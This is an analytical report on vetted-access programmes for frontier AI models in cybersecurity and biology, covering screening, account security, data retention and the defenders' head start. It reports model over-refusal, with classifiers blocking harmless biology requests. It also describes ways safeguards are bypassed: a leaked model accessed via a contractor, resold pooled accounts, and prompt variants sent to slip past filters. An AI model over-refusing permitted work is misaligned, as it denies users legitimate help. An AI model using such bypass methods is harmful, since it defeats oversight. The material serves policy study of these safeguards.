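Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user must also switch it on before making a request, and the ordinary safeguards apply whenever it is off. Software that uses the API must also select the right level. Members may therefore wonder why the model still refuses them, but they are less likely to use the looser settings by accident.

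Even with Daybreak switched on, OpenAI's systems can still stop, slow or redirect a request, and the model may refuse it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more frequent checks on requests that involve high-risk behaviour, and more monitoring for rule-breaking. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI also advises members to run security work in isolation from sensitive systems and to monitor what the model does. This is sensible, because a member with permission to test one machine may be unable to undo what the model does to another.

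Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they may not pass Daybreak on to customers, resell it or build it into a product. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. Daybreak does not include zero data retention. An organisation that already has it can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

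### Refusal and withdrawal

In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five factors that could lead Anthropic to refuse an organisation. The first two were that the organisation's main business might fall outside defence and that Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it was. The third was a legal environment that made it likely that someone would divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. The fourth was whether it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, which made Anthropic more cautious. The fifth was the tier, because higher tiers had stricter requirements.

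By 2 December Anthropic had removed this list from the page, though it may still use the same factors. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic encourages those with stronger evidence to do so. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a rejected individual's verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

Both companies can also take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it may remove a firm that serves clients without approval. Under OpenAI's rules for individuals, members can lose access if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key. To regain access, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

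Members can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI admitted that a technical problem in its verification process had led it to remove some individuals from Blue. It apologised but made them reapply under the current rules, and did not promise to readmit them. Kembery and Reed wanted developers to set out in advance when they would withdraw access. The companies now do this fairly well for account security, but their rules on conduct leave them a great deal of discretion.

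| | OpenAI: Daybreak, 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program, 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Blue: individuals and organisations. Red: organisations only | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity, professional use and further details on request | Identity and a description of the work; Red Team applicants add proof of skill and of a security programme or testing business |
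| Models | Blue: reduced refusals up to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Red: also GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | All tiers: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| What stays blocked | Cyber abuse and unauthorised testing; some other refusals remain | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among others; lower tiers block more |
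| Data retention | Zero data retention is a separate arrangement | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption |
| Account security | Individuals: physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber: registered internet addresses | Multi-factor authentication for all; background checks and controlled devices for the upper tiers |
| Use for clients | Not allowed; separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |
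| Refusal or withdrawal | Failed verification, unavailable region, inadequate account security or misuse | Failed verification, insufficient evidence, policy violations or unapproved client work |

### One request at three levels of access

A programmer who maintains an open-source image library might find a bug that makes it crash. They might then ask for a working exploit to find out whether an attacker could use the bug to take over somebody's computer.

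Without verification, the programmer would probably be blocked on Claude Fable 5.2, and an older model would answer instead. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's safeguards might stop the request or send it to a fallback model. Both companies still allow ordinary users to review their own code and write patches. If the bug is easy to fix, the programmer may not need the exploit.

Suppose the programmer then gets approval as an individual. Defense Access lets them use Mythos 5.2, but their request falls on the border between two tiers, because Defense covers checking whether a flaw is real and Red Team covers developing exploits. The model should help assess how dangerous the crash is, but it may stop before producing a reliable exploit. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards still block some permitted work by mistake.

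Daybreak Blue would not change how GPT-6.2 Astra responds to the programmer. To use the access, they would have to choose GPT-6 Sol and switch Daybreak on. Sol might still refuse the request, because OpenAI lists exploit validation as a use for Red.

If the programmer is also on the red team of a company approved for the upper level, they can make the same request at work. Under Red Team Access, Mythos 5.2 should help build the exploit if the programmer uses the right workspace. Under Daybreak Red, they could use GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-5.6-Cyber, and perhaps GPT-6 Cyber. The company's approval does not cover the programmer's personal account, so the same request can still be refused there.

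Neither company allows the programmer to try the exploit on a stranger's server. The model may be unable to identify the server's owner, so enforcement depends partly on the company noticing suspicious traffic patterns.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and sells Claude through its cloud service. Customers who want to use Anthropic's verification programme on Google's Agent Platform must agree to share their data with Anthropic. Google also limited initial access to one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September 2026.

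As of early December, there was no sign that Google had published rules like those of Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program, setting out levels, required evidence and grounds for withdrawal. There was also no sign that Meta or xAI had any programme that gives vetted defenders looser safeguards. These companies may still make private arrangements, as Anthropic did with the Glasswing members it never named, but a defender outside those arrangements cannot know what it would take to qualify.

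## How is access to biological capabilities and data divided?

Tiered access is harder to run in biology than in cybersecurity, mainly because defenses against biological threats take longer to develop and distribute. When a company learns of a flaw in its software, it can often send every customer a fix within days. A vaccine against a new disease usually takes months or years to develop and longer to reach everyone, and people die in the meantime. Giving defenders a model a month before attackers get it therefore achieves less in biology.

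Honest users are also harder to recognise in biology than in cybersecurity. Penetration testers can earn professional certificates, and every system they attack has an owner who can give permission. Biologists work in thousands of university departments, hospitals and small companies, and a virus has no owner who can authorise work on it. A university's biosafety committee can approve an experiment, but a researcher may ask a model hundreds of questions before proposing one.

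Many of the most useful AI tools in biology are small, specialised models that university groups train and publish. Access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic don't affect them.

Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in cybersecurity, because a pathogen design, unlike a working software exploit, can't be used immediately. The attacker still has to make the pathogen, which takes skill, equipment and materials, and gives other people, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA, a chance to notice.

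### What CB-1 and CB-2 mean for access

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it can help people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the experts needed to make novel ones. Anthropic's Mythos models have passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

Vetting people before exempting them from the classifiers suits CB-1 well. Someone with only basic training would struggle to pose as a virology department. A real virologist would pass the vetting but would learn less from the model about making a known weapon.

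Vetting would work less well for a model past CB-2, because the expert teams who could do the most with it may have the same degrees and publications as honest applicants. Anthropic would then have to rely more on monitoring approved users, or withhold the most dangerous abilities from nearly everyone.

Anthropic's own warnings suggest its models may be getting close. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which frontier models could accelerate. Such programmes presumably employ trained scientists, so this concern goes beyond the untrained person CB-1 describes.

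Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the recent changes to the company's policy. The update may be justified, but outsiders can rely less on a threshold that the developer revises as its models approach it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

CB-1 reflects the worry that a model could make up for a person's lack of training. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled demanding virology work.

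The trial's main measure was how many people completed the whole series. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

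The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, even though they scored well on written biology tests. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, or about people with some training, who may get more from the same advice because they can tell when it is wrong. Developers currently rely heavily on written tests when they decide how tightly to restrict access to biological capabilities, so the trial would be worth repeating with each generation of models.

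### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 without waiting for such evidence, blocking almost all biology questions and sending them to an older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that this quickly caused a backlash among AI researchers. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the safeguards.

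Access is hard to divide because dangerous and beneficial biology often involve the same work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. One common blood pressure drug came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Its classifiers therefore block clearly harmful and dual-use requests and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very probably harmless. In August Anthropic narrowed that margin. It rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology questions were then about 85% less likely to trigger the switch to a weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement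 doesn't include a figure for how many it missed.

The change mostly helped doctors with clinical questions and people with everyday ones, such as patients trying to understand their test results. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

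Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic exempted some professional users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and kept its information secure. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that they might get exemptions if the biology classifiers interfered with their projects.

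Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced a larger programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now lets vetted life scientists use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with "more permissive" biology safeguards, wording that implies some blocks remain. Approved scientists could also use Mythos 5.2 after its release in November 2026.

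For some users, looser safeguards may matter more than a stronger model. On a benchmark in which models design new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A protein designer with a fully unblocked Opus would therefore lose little by not having Mythos, at least on this test.

Approved scientists also have to accept Anthropic's default 30-day retention of Mythos traffic. For now, the company lets some members of its cybersecurity programme keep zero data retention, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists. The retention requirement could deter a drug company that wants to keep its unpublished compounds secret.

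Such a company may also hesitate because Anthropic has begun to do biology itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and plans early-stage drug research in areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, Anthropic now decides which biologists get its best model while running its own biological research. This is a good argument for publishing its criteria and letting outsiders check how it applies them.

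Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers researchers 10,000 places on a free or discounted subscription to the company's ordinary products for a year. This helps laboratories with little money, but it does not exempt them from the biology safeguards.

### OpenAI's programmes for life scientists

OpenAI has separate programmes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences. It launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for selected business customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI limited access to organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate life-science research, and have strong security and governance. On 11 September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*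 (2026).

Organisations that want to use the general models for biology apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They must prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics and supervised teaching.

The conditions focus on insider threats. They include channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. If the organisation suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

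OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If somebody misuses an organisation's credentials and a third party claims damages, the organisation has to cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. A large drug company has lawyers and security staff to deal with such terms, while a university group of three people would have to persuade its administration to accept them. A biologist without an institution cannot apply, which makes the programme stricter than OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, where individuals can get Daybreak Blue.

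OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* promises select institutions a "less restricted version" of its services and concedes that the standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research. OpenAI does not specify in the programme's terms which blocks it lifts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid all users, vetted or not, to develop biological weapons. But a scientist comparing the two companies' programmes can't tell in advance which legitimate requests each model would still refuse.

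### Specialised tools that anyone can download

A biologist who fails the vetting can still use many biological design tools, which are models that predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange et al., 2023) points out that rules written for large language models fit these tools badly, because the tools take less computing power to train and their developers often publish them. The paper recommends access management, among other measures.

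The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has since developed that idea. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that developers make risky tools available to legitimate users under controls. The life sciences already control access to other resources in similar ways. For example, researchers who want to study patients' genomes often have to apply to a committee and promise to protect the data.

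In May 2024 Google DeepMind let scientists use its protein model AlphaFold 3 through a website, with limits on what they could do, but withheld the code. Many scientists objected that they could not check or build on the work. Six months later DeepMind published the code and began giving the weights, for non-commercial use, to academics who applied. By then other groups were publishing similar models with fewer conditions.

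Many university groups can't afford to host a model and review applications as a company like Google can, especially once the grant that paid for the tool has run out. Managed access would be more realistic if a funder or a national laboratory hosted risky tools for many groups and vetted each user once. It would also have to apply only to the few tools that add serious risk, since most biological models have no obvious use in a weapon.

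General models may make these open tools more dangerous. Someone who can't install a specialised tool or interpret its output can do little with it, but a capable general model could do both for them. A developer deciding what its model may help with should therefore consider which tools the model can operate, as well as what information it can provide.

### Leaving dangerous data out

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights can try to prevent the model from learning dangerous things during training. Brixi and colleagues did this with Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, which the Arc Institute and its partners released openly in February 2025. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. As intended, the model performed poorly on these viruses.

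Fine-tuning can give the model some of the ability that the exclusion was meant to prevent. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viral data its developers had left out. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen, though it did only modestly better than chance on one prediction task relevant to misuse. This is a long way from designing a working pathogen, but anyone with the weights, the data and some expertise can try again with better methods, and the developers cannot stop them.

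This weakness has led some scientists to propose restricting the data itself. Axios reported in April 2026 that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026) proposes the most detailed scheme, with five Biosecurity Data Levels modelled on the biosafety levels that determine how securely a laboratory must handle a pathogen.

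Most biological data would be at the lowest level, BDL-0, and stay open to everyone. Higher levels cover data that would be more helpful to a model in learning what makes a virus dangerous, with the most worrying data at BDL-4. The controls are tighter at higher levels, ranging from checks on who is using the data to secure computing environments where approved researchers can analyse the data but not take a copy away.

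Such controls can't do much about data that is already public, since copies exist worldwide. They are more promising for new experimental results, particularly measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour, which are expensive to produce and which a model can't easily infer from sequences alone. Restricting a small amount of such data could limit many future models at once, including those whose developers have no access programme. But funders, journals and databases in many countries would have to apply the same levels, because developers could train on any copy left open.

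### Does restriction slow down defensive research?

Many scientists object that all these restrictions fall on the people who protect the public from disease. Vaccine developers need to know how a virus spreads and escapes immunity, and an attacker would want the same information. In an outbreak, a two-week wait for approval could lead to deaths. Small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries are likely to wait longest, although they may be the first to encounter a new disease.

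Developers reply that vetted researchers can get access and that developers can directly help the most valuable projects. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI sponsors vetted outside developers to build tools for pandemic preparedness with GPT-Rosalind. This is a clear example of differential access, since OpenAI chooses defensive work and pays for it.

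The reply is convincing for established institutions but much less so for everyone else. By Anthropic's account, its best public model was of no use to professional biologists between June and August 2026, while the company was still building the programme meant to help them. It is less clear how much research this delayed. Biologists could still use Opus models, and Axios noted in April that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had yet passed the final phase of clinical trials.

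The case for restriction also depends on how real the threat is. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found examples of its systems being used in ways that could have contributed to biological weapons development, though Business Standard reports that the claim met some scepticism. Even if the probability of harm is low, the harm could be large and irreversible enough to justify checking who asks for help with the most dangerous work. To avoid making known public-health laboratories wait during an outbreak, developers could approve them in advance, agree on an emergency contact, and let them vouch for smaller partners who would otherwise have to apply from scratch.

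## How well can screening tell safe users from dangerous ones?

Approving laboratories and security teams in advance only helps if the developer can tell which applicants are safe. Developers try to do this with know-your-customer screening, the banking practice of checking who a customer is and what they do, both before and during service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to the computing power used to train AI, describes it as a way to verify clients' "identity and intent". Screening can verify identity fairly well, but documents can't show what an applicant plans to do. Even a correct judgement may not last, because an honest user can lose a password or be pressured by a criminal or a government.

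### What each check establishes

A government-issued ID and a live selfie give the developer good evidence that the applicant is the person named on the document. If that person breaks the rules, the developer can stop them from signing up again under another email address, and the police know whom to look for. Checking identity probably deters casual wrongdoers, but it does little against somebody who has no record yet or who pays a stranger to apply for them. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, though an attacker's device may also be healthy.

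Affiliation with an organisation adds some evidence about an applicant's character, because their employer has usually interviewed them, supervises them and would suffer if they misused the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests checking an organisation's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of the staff who will get access. For higher-risk models, it suggests developers might allow access only from secured terminals in controlled buildings. But checks made at the time of application miss staff who join later, and a contractor may get access without the developer ever learning their name.

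An applicant's stated purpose is the weakest evidence, since a thief can copy the wording of an honest penetration tester. It becomes more useful after the applicant gets access, when the developer can compare it with what they ask the model to do.

Account security helps ensure that the person logging in is the one the developer approved, but an approved user with bad intentions can also have excellent account security.

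Only monitoring covers what people do with the model. But a penetration tester's traffic looks much like an attacker's, and the developer can't see what users do with the answers they save.

### Why most rejected applicants are honest

Suppose 100,000 people apply to an access programme and 100 of them are malicious. If the developer's check rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones, it would admit 10 malicious users and reject 4,995 legitimate ones. Of the 5,085 people rejected, 90 would be malicious, which is under 2%.

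A rejection is poor evidence that an applicant is dangerous, even when the screening check is quite accurate, because malicious people make up such a small share of applicants (a low base rate). Suppose a check rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones. If 10 of 100,000 applicants were malicious, the check would reject nine of them and about 5,000 legitimate applicants.

The check still reduces the share of malicious users, from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 people admitted. Whether this justifies nearly 5,000 wrongful rejections depends on how much harm the 90 rejected malicious applicants could have done, and on whether a wrongly rejected applicant is delayed by a few days or loses their livelihood.

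A stricter check might stop 99% of the malicious applicants but reject 20% of the legitimate ones, perhaps because it requires certificates that many good researchers don't have. It would admit one malicious applicant and reject 19,980 legitimate ones. The original check rejects about 56 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops. Switching to the stricter check would reject another 1,665 legitimate applicants for each additional malicious one stopped.

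Alternatively, the developer could keep the original check and monitor the people it admits. Suppose monitoring catches 80% of the malicious users and wrongly suspends one in 1,000 of the others. The developer could then use a looser entry check, such as one that stops 70% of malicious applicants and rejects 1% of the rest.

| Arrangement | Malicious users admitted | Malicious users remaining | Legitimate users rejected or suspended |
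|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 10 | 10 | 4,995 |
| Stricter check | 1 | 1 | 19,980 |
| Original check with monitoring | 10 | 2 | about 5,090 |
| Looser check with monitoring | 30 | 6 | about 1,100 |

With these numbers, adding monitoring to the original check does nearly as well as the stricter check and turns away about a quarter as many honest users. But by the time monitoring catches malicious users, they have already used the model, perhaps for weeks. A strict entry check makes more sense where one answer could do lasting damage, as with help on a novel pathogen. The table is also based on the assumption that monitoring works equally well on everyone, although people who get past the entry check are probably more skilful than those who don't.

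Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, so repeated applications matter too. If attempts were independent and had the original error rates, 27 of the 100 malicious applicants would get in within three attempts, and only about 12 legitimate applicants would still lack access. Real attempts aren't independent, because somebody who lacks a business registration this week will probably lack one next week. A developer can keep most of the benefit of reapplying for honest applicants by asking for new evidence each time and linking each person's attempts to one identity.

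As of early December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic had published error rates for their programmes. Complaints suggest that wrongful rejections happen. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who lost Daybreak Blue after more than a month because of a technical fault at OpenAI describes failing the new verification. If this is accurate, the same person passed and failed within a fairly short time. But a few complaints can't show how often wrongful rejections happen, because people who pass have little reason to post.

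### Evidence from company registration, DNA orders and genomic data

Older screening regimes provide some data. Firms that set up companies for clients are supposed to identify their customers much as banks do, because criminals use anonymous companies to move money. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers with different degrees of apparent risk, including possible terrorist financiers. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity document.

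The experiment measured whether firms carried out the checks, so it can't show how well a check works when a firm does it properly. OpenAI and Anthropic may well be more diligent than a small registration firm, since either company would be blamed for a serious attack by an approved user. But they also earn money from the customers they approve.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered criminal money. This is a reason not to expect too much of customer screening, but developers can't use the figure as an error rate, because it reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks and leaves out criminals whom the banks' checks deterred.

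Companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders as well as their customers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) describes a test that Edison, Toner and Esvelt ran with the FBI's approval. They sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 providers, and 36 supplied the fragments.

Experts who knew how screening worked ran this test, and most attackers would be less capable. Screening was also largely voluntary, and selling the fragments was legal. Still, the result matters for AI access. DNA providers often look closely at a customer only after their software flags an order, so a disguised order may never prompt that check. A developer that checks permission only for dual-use requests would have the same problem whenever its classifier failed to recognise one. But the developer has an advantage over a DNA company because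 it sees a long series of requests and may recognise the project later.

Controlled-access genomic databases are the closest comparison for judging users by their stated purpose. To get individual-level data from dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database, researchers describe their project, their institution co-signs the application, and a committee checks that the project fits what the patients agreed to. Such committees can evidently vet thousands of scientists without stopping research. *Data Use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and Future Directions* (Paltoo et al., 2014) reported that 2,221 investigators had received data from 304 studies, which led to 924 publications.

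Those numbers don't show how many recipients broke the rules. In one known case, the NIH concluded that a professor at Cleveland State University had used data for unapproved research on race and intelligence, and the university dismissed him in 2022. He had a real identity, a real employer and an approved purpose. The violation became known because the research was public, whereas an attacker would hide the work. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can detect misuse more easily than the NIH could, because it can examine users' requests.

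### Screening customers who rent computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed screening a different group of customers, those who rent large amounts of computing power, or compute, to train models. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. A Chinese company that could not legally import the chips could therefore still use them over the internet.

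Under the proposal, the US government would set a threshold for the total number of computing operations, high enough to exclude developers not working at the frontier. It would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Cloud companies would have to keep records on customers above the threshold, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. They would also need to cooperate with each other, since a customer could otherwise split a training run between several of them.

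Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off rented compute at any time, which nobody can do with an exported chip. They also expect the scheme to need little intrusion, because providers already measure usage for billing. A developer that screens users of a finished model often has to examine their prompts to find misuse, so compute screening is easier to reconcile with confidentiality. But a provider can learn little from usage figures about why a customer is computing. The proposal also covers only model development. Someone who misuses a finished model would normally use far too little compute to reach such a threshold, so compute screening can't replace checks on a model's users.

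### How outsiders got access

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cites Bloomberg's report that they were able to do this partly because one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems, and Tech Brew (2026) reports that the company had "no evidence" of an effect on its own systems.

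Stricter vetting of the Glasswing members would not have prevented this, because the group did not get in by applying. David Lindner, who runs security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". Small individual risks do add up across that many people. If each of 5,000 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%, compared with about 39% for 500 people. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but one chat group's success is weak evidence for that.

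Public reports describe the theft and resale of ordinary accounts much more often. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) covers research by Google and its security firm Mandiant into criminals who run AI models with credentials stolen from companies. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The thief supplied a resale service that charges about $60 a month for access that would legitimately cost $100 to $250.

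LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, mentions discounts of up to 97%. It also describes sellers who promise a free replacement if the developer blocks an account, which makes blocking a business expense for them. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes another service, which had 881 registered users and sent their prompts to Anthropic through a pool of accounts. Anthropic had no direct relationship with those users, so any check it made applied to the account holder. Pooling also makes monitoring harder, because one account's traffic may come from many people.

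Poison Claude advertised generally available models, such as Opus 4.8, and these reports don't show that criminals have resold Mythos or Daybreak access. But an account with reduced refusals would presumably be worth more to them than an ordinary one. The Hacker News lists access restrictions, along with cost and privacy, among the reasons people turn to resellers. Some of the 4,995 legitimate applicants in the example might turn to them too. This would be a serious risk, because the reseller can read every prompt, including a bug hunter's notes on an unfixed flaw.

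### Why programmes require hardware keys

In the example, the original check admits 94,905 legitimate users. If criminals steal one in 1,000 of these users' accounts in a year, they gain about 95 accounts, nearly ten times the number of malicious applicants the check admitted. Even a perfect entry check would not prevent these thefts. A login method that stops nine in ten of them would reduce the number to nine or ten, without rejecting anyone for lacking credentials.

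Phishing is the best argument for OpenAI's rule that individual members of its cybersecurity programme use a physical security key. The key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing a thief can reuse.

OpenAI tightened its account security requirements in steps. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published in April, said that from 1 June individuals who used the most permissive models would have to turn on a setting that disables passwords, removes account recovery by email or text message and shortens login sessions. They could still choose a passkey stored in software until the hardware rule began to apply on 1 September. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing, and OpenAI relied on their word.

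A hardware key protects a user's login, but attackers can still steal access tokens, the temporary codes that keep the user logged in. Help Net Security reports that one group got past passwords and multi-factor authentication by tricking people into handing over active tokens. A hardware key also doesn't protect the API keys that software often uses to access a model. Shorter sessions and Anthropic's weekly replacement of API keys limit how long a stolen token or key stays useful. The stricter rules can also lock out honest users, because OpenAI's support staff can't recover an account with Advanced Account Security if a member loses every key and backup.

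### Why programmes retain data, and why customers object

Once someone logs in with stolen credentials, the developer can only notice a change in behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says stolen corporate credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Retaining data also helps against attackers who spread their work across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it can miss the pattern.

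During Anthropic's 30-day retention period, automated systems examine prompts and outputs, and a small group of approved staff may read content in certain cases, such as when a system flags it. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. A patient attacker could spread a project over more than 30 days, and companies disagree about how long a retention period is enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's cloud service uses a retention period of 90 days for standard abuse monitoring and 60 days for designated models, including Mythos and Fable.

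Many customers can't easily accept any of these retention periods. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain unpublished safety reports. The logs are also a target for theft, since a thief could learn from security teams' prompts which flaws remain unfixed. When Fable 5 came out, the research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the retention rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. Anthropic acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models under this rule.

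Both companies have since designed systems that monitor traffic without letting their own staff read it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends warnings to the customer's staff, who decide what to do. This suits a bank that wants to know about a stolen account. It works badly if the bank's reviewer is misusing the model, or if the whole organisation is a front.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing handles that case better. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can then restrict the account, but it can't read the prompts to find out whether a suspected attack was an authorised test. The customer may have to share them to show that it was, so a false alarm can still lead to some loss of confidentiality.

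Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' positions in August, but they have since moved closer together. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic still retained data by default, but its *Covered Models* offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable models for their own internal applications. Under its data rules of early November, OpenAI also kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It reserved the right to withdraw approved zero retention for particular models after written notice. It may then keep flagged content and let people read it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A law firm that promises its clients zero retention should therefore plan for the possibility that OpenAI will withdraw it.

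## What has restricted access achieved so far?

Screening, monitoring and data retention burden honest users. In cybersecurity, developers justify that burden mainly by the head start that restricted access gives defenders. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

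This argument depends on vetted defenders finding a flaw, somebody confirming it and writing a fix, and users installing the fix, all before attackers get an equally capable model. If any step fails, users are still exposed to the flaw when the head start ends.

### A worked example

Suppose defenders get a restricted model 17 weeks before attackers have anything as good. In the first week, the model finds 1,000 real flaws. Human reviewers can then confirm and report 50 a week. The software's maintainers take two weeks to write each fix, and users take another six weeks to install it.

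Reviewers have to report a flaw by the end of week 9 for users to be safe from it by week 17. That gives them eight weeks of reviewing, enough for 400 flaws, so the other 600 are still open when attackers catch up.

| Change to the example | Flaws closed before attackers catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| The model finds the flaws in half a week | 425 |
| Maintainers write each fix in one week | 450 |
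| Users install each fix in three weeks | 550 |
| Reviewers handle 100 flaws a week | 800 |
| The lead lasts 30 weeks, or about seven months | 1,000 |

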